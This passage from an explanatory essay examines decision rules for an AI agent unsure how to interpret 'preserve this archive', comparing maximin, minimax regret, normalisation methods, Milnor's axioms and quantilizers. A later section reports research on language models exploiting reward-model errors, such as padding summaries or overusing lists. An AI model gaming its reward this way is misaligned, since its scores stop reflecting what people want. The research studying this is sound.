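| Leave the papers alone | 65 | 0 | none | none |

Leaving the papers alone has the largest regret in the table, 65 points under Contents, but this is only a missed opportunity, since the archive ends up as it would have without the agent. Destructive scanning has a smaller regret under Originals, 40 points, but destroys everything that mattered. A regret threshold loose enough to allow leaving the papers alone would also allow destructive scanning.

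If the agent is allowed to lose at most half of the baseline under any reading, careful scanning and leaving the papers alone both pass, and destructive scanning fails. The threshold also doesn't change when the conservation laboratory opens, as Mogensen and Thorstad wanted. The agent still needs another way to choose between the two options that pass. If no loss is allowed under any reading, only leaving the papers alone passes, and an agent with this threshold could never accept a small loss under one reading for a large gain under another.

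Applying the definition to one reading at a time differs from the approach of Marklund and colleagues, who average over the designer's uncertainty about the reward function. With a credence of 70% in Contents, the average baseline is 36.5 and destructive scanning averages 70, so scanning is a clear improvement by their definition. As with the expected value rule, the average does not show the total loss under Originals.

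The baseline also depends on a prediction of what would happen without the agent. If the archive's roof is about to collapse, the baseline is close to zero under both readings, and almost anything the agent does will pass, including pulping papers it could have carried to safety.

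## Putting different readings on a common scale

Maximin and minimax regret both compare a number under Contents with a number under Originals. The source of those numbers determines whether the comparison is meaningful.

One standard method, developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derives numerical values for options from choices between gambles. Suppose an archivist is certain that the Originals reading is right. Of her three options, she ranks leaving the papers alone best, careful scanning second and destructive scanning worst. To place careful scanning on a scale between the other two, we offer her a gamble that ends in either leaving the papers alone or scanning them destructively. We ask what chance of leaving them alone would make the gamble exactly as good as careful scanning for certain. If she says three in four, careful scanning belongs three quarters of the way from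 the worst option to the best. The values 0, 30 and 40 fit her answer, but so do 0, 300 and 400, or 10, 40 and 50.

In general, if a list of values V represents a reading of a goal, then so does aV + b for any positive a and any b. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. We can match two thermometers by putting them in the same water, but there is no obvious equivalent for two readings of a goal.

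### What happens if the unit changes

Multiplying every Originals value by ten leaves that reading exactly as it was. The archive table becomes:

| Option | Contents | Originals × 10 | Worst value | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan destructively | 100 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Scan carefully | 70 | 300 | 70 | 100 |
| Leave the papers alone | 35 | 400 | 35 | 65 |

Minimax regret now selects leaving the papers alone instead of careful scanning, because damage to the papers counts for ten times as much. Maximin switches the opposite way, from leaving the papers alone to careful scanning. The high numbers make careful scanning look good under Originals, so the agent guards against a bad result under Contents instead. With a credence of 70% in Contents, the expected value rule also switches, from destructive scanning to leaving the papers alone.

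A less extreme change may make no difference. Let k be the number of Contents points that one Originals point is worth, with both zeros unchanged. Maximin selects leaving the papers alone if k is below about 1.17 and careful scanning if k is higher. Minimax regret selects destructive scanning if k is below 0.75, careful scanning if k is between 0.75 and 6.5, and leaving the papers alone if k is above 6.5.

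### What each rule needs

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of comparison between moral theories, which also apply to readings of a goal. Two readings are *level-comparable* if we can say whether an option's value under one is higher than an option's value under the other. They are *unit-comparable* if we can say how large a gain under one is relative to a gain under the other.

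| Rule | What it compares across readings | What the readings must share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | Levels | A zero and a unit |
| Minimax regret | Differences | A unit |
| Expected value rule | Differences | A unit |
| Satisficing with a separate threshold for each reading | Nothing | Neither |

As an exception to the last row, a threshold set as a percentage of the best value needs a meaningful zero within each reading, though it needs no comparison between readings. If we add 100 to every value under Originals, destructive scanning scores 100 and the best option 140, so destroying every original passes a 70% threshold. An archivist can avoid this by naming an outcome, such as "at least as good as careful scanning", instead of a percentage. The versions of robust satisficing that blend readings or average over them do need comparison between readings, because they add values from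 different readings.

### When maximin and minimax regret agree

Suppose the best option under every reading has the same value, B. The regret of option a under reading i is then B − Vᵢ(a), and its largest regret is

max over i of (B − Vᵢ(a)) = B − (min over i of Vᵢ(a))

B is the same for every option, so the option with the lowest maximum regret also has the highest worst value, and maximin and minimax regret select the same option. The proof also covers mixtures of options and policies over many steps.

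In the archive example, adding 60 to every value under Originals makes the best option worth 100 under both readings. The worst values are then 60 for destructive scanning, 70 for careful scanning and 35 for leaving the papers alone. Maximin now selects careful scanning, as minimax regret does with or without the added 60.

Since each reading's zero is arbitrary, we can always set it at the best option available under that reading. Maximin with the zeros set this way is minimax regret. An agent that prefers ordinary maximin needs a different zero that it can defend, such as the state of the archive if nobody intervenes.

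### Three ways to set the unit

A *normalisation* is a procedure for putting the values of different readings on a common scale. The simplest kind picks some statistic of each reading's values and makes it equal across readings. Liu and colleagues did this when they gave every reward function in their candidate set the same average and standard deviation. Three common choices are:

- Range: (V − worst) / (best − worst)
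- Best-to-average: (V − average) / (best − average)
- Variance: (V − average) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If a reading gives every option the same value, all three formulas would divide by zero, but the agent can ignore that reading because it can't affect the choice.

Under Contents, the values 100, 70 and 35 have a range of 65, an average of 68.3 and a standard deviation of 26.6. Under Originals, the values 0, 30 and 40 have a range of 40, an average of 23.3 and a standard deviation of 17.0. Dividing each regret by the reading's new unit gives:

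| Normalisation | One Originals point in Contents points | Largest regret, scan destructively | Largest regret, scan carefully | Largest regret, leave alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range | 1.63 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Best-to-average | 1.90 | 2.40 | 0.95 | 2.05 |
| Variance | 1.56 | 2.35 | 1.13 | 2.45 |

Minimax regret selects careful scanning under each normalisation. With the range and best-to-average formulas, maximin must select the same option, because each reading's best option is worth 1. With variance normalisation, the best values are 1.19 and 0.98, so the two rules could differ, but here they agree.

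In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong considers what each statistic measures when the options are all the policies an agent could follow. The range is the gap between the best and worst results the agent could achieve. Armstrong doubts that the worst result should matter, and thinks counting it might leave the agent open to extortion. The best-to-average gap is the difference between acting perfectly and acting at random. Armstrong finds this statistic the most appealing, because the purpose of an agent with a single goal is to move from random to perfect action. He says he doesn't fully understand what the variance means.

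A reader of Armstrong's post suggests using resources instead, scaling the readings so that an extra dollar is worth the same under each one. For the archive, the unit could be an extra hour of staff time. This bases the scale on the small changes that most decisions involve, rather than on disasters that nobody is contemplating. But it fails for a reading under which more staff time would achieve almost nothing, because dividing by the tiny value of that time makes everything else under that reading look enormous.

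### How the range exaggerates small stakes

Suppose the boxes contain modern office printouts and we have a real common unit, perhaps because the archivist can say what she would pay. The Contents values are unchanged, but the printouts matter so little as objects that the Originals values are 0, 3 and 4. The largest regret is then 4 for destructive scanning, 30 for careful scanning and 65 for leaving the printouts alone, so minimax regret selects destructive scanning.

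Range normalisation turns 0, 3 and 4 into 0, 0.75 and 1, as it did with 0, 30 and 40. The agent goes back to careful scanning, which gives up 30 points if Contents is right to save 3 points if Originals is right. Best-to-average and variance normalisation have the same effect, because they also remove the difference between a reading with little at stake and one with a lot.

Range normalisation also favours compromises, even bad ones. Destructive scanning and leaving the papers alone are each best under one reading and worst under the other, so each has a largest regret of 1, the highest possible. Any option that is even slightly better than the worst under both readings has a smaller largest regret. If careful scanning were worth only 36 under Contents and 1 under Originals, its largest regret would be 0.98, and minimax regret would still select it. An agent that can randomise would do better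 by tossing a coin to choose between the two extremes, which has a largest regret of 0.5.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, give a different objection to the range. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in a moral theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. If she equalises the ranges over everything she might ever do, the lie is as bad under the first theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is under the second. If she maximises expected value, she would then refuse to lie, even if her credence in the absolute ban were only 0.000001%.

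### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise variances because they think this gives theories "equal say", meaning that two theories with equal credence have equal influence on decisions. An absolutist theory puts nearly every option at one of two extremes, so its values have a high variance for their range, and equalising variances scales those values down.

They also offer two formal arguments. One starts from the idea that a reading has no influence if it gives every option the same value. If we treat a reading's values as coordinates, Contents is the point (100, 70, 35). Its influence is then its distance from the nearest point whose coordinates are all equal, which is (68.3, 68.3, 68.3). This distance is 46.0 for Contents and 29.4 for Originals, and it is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. But this assumes straight-line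 distance. If distance is instead the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports equalizing the range.

The other argument comes from voting. Suppose we know nothing about how an agent divides its credence among theories, and we add a tiny amount of credence to one of them. The chance that this tips a choice between two options is proportional to the difference in value between them according to that theory. If it does, the gain by the theory's own standard is that difference. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the difference squared, and its average over all pairs of options is proportional to the variance of the values the theory assigns to the options.

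That argument depends on credences, so it has little force for an agent that uses minimax regret because it lacks credences. For such an agent, scaling by the range is easier to defend as equal treatment, since it gives every reading the same largest possible regret. But this kind of equality still produces the bad compromises described above.

### Which options count

All of these statistics depend on which options are listed, and most also depend on how the list divides them up. Suppose the archive buys two more fast scanners, identical to the first, and the agent lists each machine as a separate option. Under both readings, the average score moves closer to the score for destructive scanning. With best-to-average normalisation, an Originals point was worth 1.90 Contents points and is now worth 0.73. Minimax regret then selects destructive scanning, although the agent can do nothing that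 it couldn't do before. Of the methods that Armstrong compares, only the range is unaffected by copies.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that each option should have a size. Dividing an option into three versions also divides its size, so the average and the variance stay the same. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that this works when an option is divided but not when a new option with the same values is added. The reply also leaves the agent to decide how big each option is.

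Variance has a further weakness, which Armstrong considers a big worry. Suppose the agent will find itself in one of two rooms. In the first, its choices matter only under Contents, and in the second, only under Originals. The agent then learns that the first room's walls may be green or blue, with equal probability. The colour is irrelevant, but the agent could plan a different action for each colour. This adds policies, many of which mix good and bad choices. If every policy has equal weight, the variance under Contents halves, so each Contents point counts for about 41% more. The range doesn't change. Armstrong concludes that the range, though crude, has the best formal properties. It is harder to use in practice, because the agent must find its best and worst policies, whereas it can estimate a variance by sampling.

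The list of options could be *narrow*, covering only the present choice, or *broad*, covering every choice the agent might face. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow lists, because nobody can survey every possible option. But with a narrow list, even the expected value rule depends on the menu. For example, an agent that normalises by range and has a 55% credence in Contents at first scans carefully. When the conservation laboratory opens, offering a new way to save the papers, the range under Originals rises from 40 to 100, while the range under Contents rises only from 65 to 90. Each Originals point now counts for less relative to a Contents point, so the agent switches to destructive scanning.

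Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that any narrow method of this kind can also make an agent's choices cyclic, choosing B over A, C over B, and A over C. With only two options, every such method treats the stakes as equal across readings, so the agent chooses the option favoured by the readings with more total credence. Without credences, minimax regret can't choose between two options whenever two readings disagree about them, because both options have the same normalised largest regret.

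### Gustafsson's sequential argument

Gustafsson argues that methods that avoid real comparisons between theories can lead an agent to do worse by the standard of every theory it takes seriously. His example uses two moral theories, but it works equally well with two readings of a goal.

Suppose the agent gives Contents and Originals a credence of 50% each. It will soon see a letter from the archive's founder that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%. The letter also determines which collection it will handle:

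| Letter favours | Option | Value under Contents | Value under Originals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contents | Scan destructively | 5 | 1 |
| Contents | Scan carefully | 4 | 4 |
| Originals | Leave the papers alone | 1 | 5 |
| Originals | Scan carefully | 4 | 4 |

An agent that normalises within each choice treats the stakes as equal under both readings, so it follows the one with 60% probability. It scans the papers destructively if the letter favours Contents and leaves them alone if the letter favours Originals.

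If Contents is right, the letter has a 60% chance of favouring it, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Scanning carefully in both cases is worth 4. The figures are the same if Originals is right. The agent has therefore followed a plan that is worse in expectation whichever reading is right, and we can see this without comparing the readings. The problem doesn't depend on the letter affecting which collection the agent handles, since it also arises in a longer example from Gustafsson in which chance decides this separately.

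An agent that sticks to one exchange rate can't make this mistake. Under the expected value rule, it scans destructively in the first case only if an Originals point is worth less than half a Contents point, and it leaves the papers alone in the second only if an Originals point is worth more than two Contents points. No single rate meets both conditions. Minimax regret with a fixed rate is safe in this example for the same reason. If minimax regret instead normalises within each choice, the options tie both times, so the rule permits the bad plan but doesn't require it.

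One reply is that the agent should choose a plan before it sees the letter and then keep to it. Gustafsson answers that this means ignoring new evidence about which reading is right, and that nothing makes the starting moment special. A better reply is to normalise broadly, with option sizes that never change, which produces a fixed exchange rate. Gustafsson thinks those sizes have no good justification, but he concedes that maximising expected value with an arbitrary but fixed exchange rate may be the best approach available. An agent with an ambiguous goal should therefore set the rate once and keep it, rather than work out a new one for every choice.

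### Readings that may not be comparable at all

Some philosophers think there is no correct rate. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *Against Moral Hedging*, argues that comparisons of value between moral theories are not meaningful. The argument from arbitrary units also supports this view, since neither theory's ranking of gambles determines how its unit relates to the other's.

Finding a case on which two theories agree doesn't always settle how to compare their units, because different cases can give different exchange rates. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism, which adds up well-being, with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who have had less of it. Suppose the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length in years. If a drug gives nine more years to someone aged 16, the gain is 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian. For someone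 aged 64, the gains are 9 and about 0.54. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units if we assume that both theories value the younger patient's gain equally, but about 17 if we assume this for the older patient.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that in other cases the comparison is obvious. Suppose two utilitarian theories agree about humans, but only one counts animals. The natural view is that a human life has the same value under both. In their example, a world contains 100 humans and 800 animals, and each animal is worth half as much as a human. Range normalisation then makes the humans worth only a fifth as much under the theory that includes animals, simply because that theory counts more things as valuable. So a statistical method can give the wrong answer when a real comparison exists.

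A third reading can sometimes supply the rate. Suppose the archivist is unsure whether text, paper or both matter, but is sure that if both do, saving one original is worth losing two pages of text. She can reasonably use that rate to compare Contents with Originals. This won't help someone who thinks text and paper would be incomparable even if both mattered. MacAskill and colleagues accept that such a view can be reasonable.

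The archivist may not need an exact rate. If she keeps the original table and knows only that a point of paper is worth between one and five points of text, minimax regret selects careful scanning throughout that range. If she can't give even a range, she can still set a separate threshold for each reading.

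## How the choice depends on which readings are listed

Suppose a colleague tells the archive agent that many of the letters are private and that the families who donated them expected few people to read them. This suggests a third reading, "Confidentiality", under which the archive survives to the extent that it remains the closed collection the families agreed to. Destructive scanning makes a complete, searchable copy, so it is worth 0. Careful scanning is worth 10 because some pages fade before anyone copies them, and leaving the papers alone is worth 80. The regrets are now:

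| Option | Contents | Originals | Confidentiality | Largest, first two readings | Largest, all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan destructively | 0 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Scan carefully | 30 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Leave the papers alone | 65 | 0 | 0 | 65 | 65 |

The minimax regret choice switches from careful scanning to leaving the papers alone. If the agent can randomise, its best mixture changes from one third destructive scanning and two thirds careful scanning to 45% destructive scanning and 55% leaving the papers alone.

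The switch doesn't depend on how plausible the new reading is. Suppose the agent gives Confidentiality a credence of 1% and divides the rest between Contents and Originals in the old ratio of 70 to 30. Destructive scanning then averages 69.3, careful scanning 57.5 and leaving the papers alone 36.9, so the expected value rule still selects destructive scanning, and would do so until the credence in Confidentiality reached about 30%.

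The maximin choice here is still to leave the papers alone, because that option's worst value is still 35. Under both maximin and minimax regret, an extra reading can't improve any option's worst result, so it can displace the chosen option only if that option does worse under the new reading than under every reading already on the list.

If the agent had no idea how plausible Confidentiality was, it might be reasonable to let that reading determine the choice. But when the agent can estimate its plausibility at about 1%, minimax regret ignores that estimate.

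### Listing a reading twice

Suppose the list has only the first two readings again, but two people drew it up. One wrote "keep the original sheets" and the other wrote "keep the physical documents". Each option has the same value under both wordings, so the list contains Originals twice.

Maximin and minimax regret choose as before, because a repeated column changes neither an option's lowest value nor its largest regret. The expected value rule is also unaffected if the agent divides its 30% credence in Originals between the two copies. But an agent without credences might give every reading on the list the same weight, a rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Its averages depend on the number of copies:

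| Copies of Originals | Scan destructively | Scan carefully | Leave the papers alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 38.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 38 | 39 |

With one copy of the Originals reading, the two kinds of scanning tie. With two copies the agent scans carefully, and with four it leaves the papers alone. Counting the readings under which an option is good enough has the same fault. With a threshold of 75% of the best value, each option passes under one of the two readings when each is listed once. When Originals is listed twice, careful scanning and leaving the papers alone each pass under two of the three listed readings.

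Exact copies of a reading are easy to remove, but near copies are more common and harder to deal with. For example, "keep the paper", "keep the ink" and "keep the bindings" could be three readings or three parts of one.

### Milnor's axioms

The mathematician John Milnor compared rules for choosing without probabilities by asking which general conditions, or *axioms*, each one satisfies. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, began this work as a research memorandum at RAND, and later writers use the version he published in 1954. Three of the conditions matter most here. Applied to readings, they are:

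- Column duplication: listing a reading twice doesn't change the choice.
- Row adjunction: adding an option doesn't change how the agent ranks the options it already had.
- Bonus invariance: adding the same amount to every option's value under one reading doesn't change the choice.

The last name comes from lecture slides, TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010). Each rule breaks one of the three conditions:

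| Rule | Column duplication | Row adjunction | Bonus invariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | Satisfied | Satisfied | Broken |
| Minimax regret | Satisfied | Broken | Satisfied |
| Equal-weight average | Broken | Satisfied | Satisfied |

Earlier examples showed two of these failures. Adding 10 points to every Originals value switched the maximin choice, and opening a conservation laboratory reversed the minimax regret choice between two old options.

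No rule can satisfy all three conditions along with some very weak ones: that the ranking is consistent, that the order of the readings doesn't matter, and that an option that is better under every reading ranks higher. Suppose one option is a point better than another under Contents and a point worse under Originals. Because the order of the readings doesn't matter, the two options tie, and they must still tie if Originals is listed twice. So a swap that gains a point under one reading and loses a point under each of the other two makes no difference to the ranking. By bonus invariance, this is true whichever option the agent starts with. Now make three such swaps, so that each of the three readings gains once and loses twice. The final option should tie with the first, but it is a point worse under every reading, so it must also rank lower. Row adjunction is needed because the argument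 compares options two at a time and then puts them all on one menu.

An agent might give up bonus invariance and use maximin, but Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves a similar result without that condition. Suppose one option is worth 2 and 1 under two readings, another is worth 1 and 2, and the two tie. If the second reading is listed twice, (2, 1, 1) ties with (1, 2, 2). Because the order of the readings doesn't matter, (1, 2, 2) also ties with (2, 2, 1). So (2, 1, 1) ties with (2, 2, 1), although the latter is never worse and is better under one reading. Maximin allows this tie because both options have a worst value of 1. Comparing the next-worst values would break the tie, but Gustafsson notes that the resulting rule's rankings can change when a reading is duplicated.

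Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities, so this dependence can't be a special objection to equal weights. He considers a principle that treats two possibilities as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes under them. For the archive, this principle would merge "original sheets" with "physical documents" if no possible option had different outcomes under the two readings. But he expects the principle to produce an enormous number of distinctions, since some possible option will separate almost any two descriptions.

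The TU Delft slides favour the equal-weight average because they rate row adjunction as particularly important for their field and column duplication as unimportant. They add that the average suits people who can list all the possibilities and are unlikely to be surprised. An agent interpreting "preserve this archive" is rarely in that position, so the worst-case rules seem better on this point when the possibilities are readings of a goal.

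The axioms also support maximin less firmly than they first appear to. Suppose the original list gains a reading under which the archive survives only as a meeting place for its founder's friends, nearly all of whom have died. The options are worth 5, 4 and 3 under this reading. The maximin choice switches to careful scanning, because the worst values are now 0, 4 and 3, even though the options differ by at most two points under the new reading. The minimax regret choice stays the same, since no option's regret under the new reading is above 2.

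If every possible value under one reading is below every possible value under the others, maximin depends on that reading alone. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show that Milnor's axioms don't require this, because a rule that ignores the low-value reading and applies maximin to the rest also satisfies them. The axioms single out maximin only if the ranges of possible values overlap and the rule meets one further condition. Puppe and Schlag find that the case for minimax regret also needs overlapping ranges, although that rule compares only differences in value. They also show that minimax regret keeps a limited form of row adjunction, in which a new option can change the ranking of the existing options only if it is the sole best option under some reading, as the conservation laboratory was under Originals.

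### When the list is too long

If a cautious agent lists every reading it can think of, a long enough list will contain opposite readings, and no policy can do well under both.

Take any reading and let B be the value of the best available policy under it and W the value of the worst. The exact opposite of this reading gives every policy the same value with the sign reversed, so the best it offers is −W. A policy worth V under the original reading then has these regrets:

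- Under the reading: B − V
- Under its opposite: −W − (−V) = V − W

The two regrets add up to B − W, the full range, whatever V is. So at least one of them is half the range or more, and no policy can keep its largest regret below half the range.

Under Contents, for example, the range is 65. Destructive scanning has a regret of 0 under Contents and 65 under the opposite reading. Careful scanning has regrets of 30 and 35, and leaving the papers alone has 65 and 0. The best the agent can do is aim for the midpoint, with a largest regret of 32.5.

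Compromise works better between Contents and Originals because they are not exact opposites, although they rank the options in opposite orders. If we divide each regret by its reading's range, careful scanning has a regret of 0.46 under Contents and 0.25 under Originals. The total is 0.71, whereas it would be 1 for every option if the readings were exact opposites.

Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017, for an agent that sees only a corrupted version of its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann state the theorem as follows, with Reg(π, R) for the regret of policy π under reward function R:

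max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

Here R can be any reward function with values between −1 and 1. Whatever policy the agent follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the size of the worst possible mistake. This follows from the argument above because the set contains the opposite of each of its members. The size of the worst possible mistake is the range under the reward function where it occurs, and every policy has a regret of at least half that range under either that function or its opposite.

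Under the "no free lunch" theorem, no policy does well without assumptions about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to learning a person's reward from their behaviour, which rules out no reward function if the person's way of planning is unknown. The theorem implies that an agent can do little to limit the harm from its ignorance through its choice of policy.

Removing the opposite readings from the list requires an assumption about people, for instance that they don't systematically work against their own goals. Limiting the list to simple readings doesn't remove them, because a reward and its opposite are about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests they already share many such assumptions about people.

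### When the list is too short

If the correct reading is missing from the list, the guarantees don't apply. With Contents and Originals listed, the minimax-regret mixture limits regret to 20. If Confidentiality is correct, the same mixture has a regret of about 73, out of a possible 80.

Adding readings helps only if they contribute something the others lack. Experiments with *reward models* provide some evidence on this. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers by how much people would probably like them. Developers use these scores to train language models, which can learn to exploit errors in the scores, so researchers have tried combining several reward models into an *ensemble*. Each member is in effect a slightly different reading of the same human choices.

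In an early study, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes. They made five versions of a base model that differed only in their random starting point and sample of text, and trained each version five times on the human judgements. The 25 models in each set were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when the researchers used one model's scores to select answers or to train for high-scoring ones, the other models often scored those answers differently, especially models built on a different base version.

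Ensembles of five reward models helped, and those with different bases helped most. In one test, a language model wrote many summaries of a Reddit post and the reward models picked the best. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had picked it, 87.3% for an ensemble sharing one base, and 90% for an ensemble with different bases.

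Eisenstein and colleagues also tried maximin, scoring each answer by the lowest score it received from any reward model in the ensemble. They first had to adjust the training, because a reward model's zero point can differ from prompt to prompt, which would make the minimum meaningless. Overall, the minimum did worse than the alternatives, though it did slightly better than the plain average for the smaller models on summaries. The average was usually the best method or close to it.

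Some errors remained however the scores were combined, because all the reward models made them. When the language model was a general assistant, the share of its answers written as lists rose from the 8% typical of the human-judged data to about 50%. Models trained to write high-quality summaries doubled the length of their summaries, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the answers far from anything in the original data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

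More recent results support this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using other models' judgements of its solutions instead of correct answers. The reward rose more smoothly with several judges than when the model judged itself. Accuracy improved at first, but then fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with one judge.

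Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much shared errors cost. Suppose J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The error in their average score then has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

so the panel is worth J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. They measured this for a panel of four and got about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The figure of 1.5 is probably somewhat low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like an error shared by the whole panel. But they also cite two papers from 2025, by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues, that found correlated failures across large families of models.

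Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores can't reveal a shared error. If we add any amount to an answer's true quality and subtract it from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. So agreement among judges may mean that they are right or that they share a mistake, and we need evidence from outside the panel to tell which. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from more candidates makes the problem worse. With K candidates, the bound on how far the average score overstates the winner's quality grows with √(log K), so it is about 2.2 times as large for 32 candidates as for 2.

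In a test on 120 mathematics questions, Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each question and used scores from five judges to choose one. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer 10% of the time. Choosing the answer whose lowest score was highest gave a correct answer 10.8% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for roughly 40% of the questions. Five judges did better than one by only 2.8 percentage points on average.

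Reward models are an imperfect substitute for a list of readings. They differ because of chance in training, while Contents and Originals differ because someone noticed that an archive has two separate purposes. The experiments are better evidence about lists generated automatically, such as the sample of reward functions in inverse reward design. If one process generates every reading from the same data, a larger sample will probably have the same gaps. For the archive, asking the donors' families would add more to the list than asking five archivists who trained together.

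### Drawing the line

The agent needs a list that includes the correct reading but excludes its opposite. The simplest method is a *credence cut-off*, which drops every reading below, say, 2%. This removes Confidentiality if its credence is 1%. But a rise from 1.9% to 2.1% could take the reading from having no influence to deciding the choice. Duplicates also matter again. If Confidentiality has a credence of 3% and someone splits it into separate readings for private letters and medical files, at 1.5% each, both drop out. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses a variant that adds models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until they cover a fixed share of the agent's belief.

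A *likelihood cut-off* instead selects readings by how well they explain the evidence. Halpern and Leung report in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2018) that Epstein and Schneider proposed a rule of this kind for sets of probabilities. The rule divides the probability of the evidence on each hypothesis by the highest such probability, and keeps only the hypotheses whose ratio exceeds a threshold.

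Suppose the archivist has always let the public open any box. The probability of this is 60% if she had Contents or Originals in mind, but only 12% if she had Confidentiality in mind. Dividing each probability by the largest gives ratios of 1, 1 and 0.2, so a threshold of 0.25 removes Confidentiality. This method needs no starting credences, and adding a duplicate makes no difference because it has the same ratio as the reading it copies. Its weakness is that it keeps every reading that fits the evidence, however strange. For example, the opposite of Contents fits the archivist's behaviour as well as Contents does if the agent pairs each reading with a suitable theory of how she plans.

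The line can also depend on distance from a proxy reward, as in the set Liu and colleagues define by correlation. If a reading is positively correlated with the proxy, its opposite is negatively correlated, so the set can't contain both. The half-range result therefore doesn't apply as stated, but part of the problem remains, because the set still contains pairs of readings that agree about the proxy and are exact opposites in every other respect. In those respects, the agent has to stay close to a reference policy.

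Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper *Quantilizers* describes a method that needs no list of readings. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as what competent people do in the same situation. It ranks these actions by a proxy score, keeps the top-scoring fraction q of the distribution, and chooses an action from it at random.

For example, suppose 2 out of 100 archivists with a similar collection would scan it destructively, 58 would scan it carefully and 40 would leave it alone. The proxy is the value under Contents. With q = 10%, the quantilizer keeps the top ten archivists, 2 who scan destructively and 8 who scan carefully, and copies one of them at random. So it has a 20% chance of scanning destructively.

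Keeping only a share q of the distribution makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before. So for any cost that is never negative,

average cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average cost of the trusted distribution

Here the quantilizer destroys the papers ten times as often as the archivists do, so a cost that arises only when the papers are destroyed reaches the limit exactly. If the cost is regret under Originals, careful scanning has a cost too. The archivists then average 6.6 points of regret and the quantilizer 16, well below the limit of 66. The bound also covers readings that nobody has thought of, as long as the costs under those readings are rare or mild in the archivists' ordinary behaviour. Taylor shows that no other way of choosing has a higher average proxy score while meeting this bound for every possible cost. A policy that made some action more than 1/q times as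 likely as it is for the archivists would break the bound for a cost that only that action incurs.

A drawback is that the bound is relative. If two archivists in a hundred destroying their papers is tolerable but twenty is not, q has to be larger, and the quantilizer then improves the proxy score less. The bound also weakens quickly if the agent makes a fresh choice at every step. With q = ½ for each of ten boxes, some combinations of actions can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. The agent also needs a distribution it can trust, which may not exist for actions that no archivist has ever been able to take.

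### Softer rules

Instead of changing the list, the agent can reduce the power that a single reading has over the choice. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a mix of its best and worst values:

h × (best value) + (1 − h) × (worst value)

where h, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's optimism. With h = 0 this is maximin. In the original archive table, the agent leaves the papers alone if h is below 1/7, scans carefully if it is between 1/7 and ½, and scans destructively if it is higher.

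This makes maximin less pessimistic, but the choice still depends on which readings are listed. With the two original readings and h = 0.3, the agent chooses careful scanning. Adding Confidentiality changes the scores to 30 for destructive scanning, 28 for careful scanning and 48.5 for leaving the papers alone, so the agent leaves them alone. The new reading lowers the worst value of careful scanning and raises the best value of leaving the papers alone, regardless of how plausible the reading is.

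Hurwicz also showed that rules without credences can do little better. The post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof that if a rule ignores duplicate readings and their order, and respects dominance, only an option's best and worst values can affect its ranking. For example, an option worth 0 under one reading and 100 under another ties with an option worth 100 and 0. If the second reading is duplicated, (0, 100, 100) ties with (100, 0, 0), so an option that is excellent under two of three readings ranks no higher than one that is excellent under only one. Changing the middle value to anything between 0 and 100 makes no difference, because dominance places the option between two that tie. The post's author was drawn to Hurwicz's approach but came to think it too restrictive. A reader replied that this is to be expected,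 since an agent that refuses to use probabilities has no principled way to weigh the middle cases.

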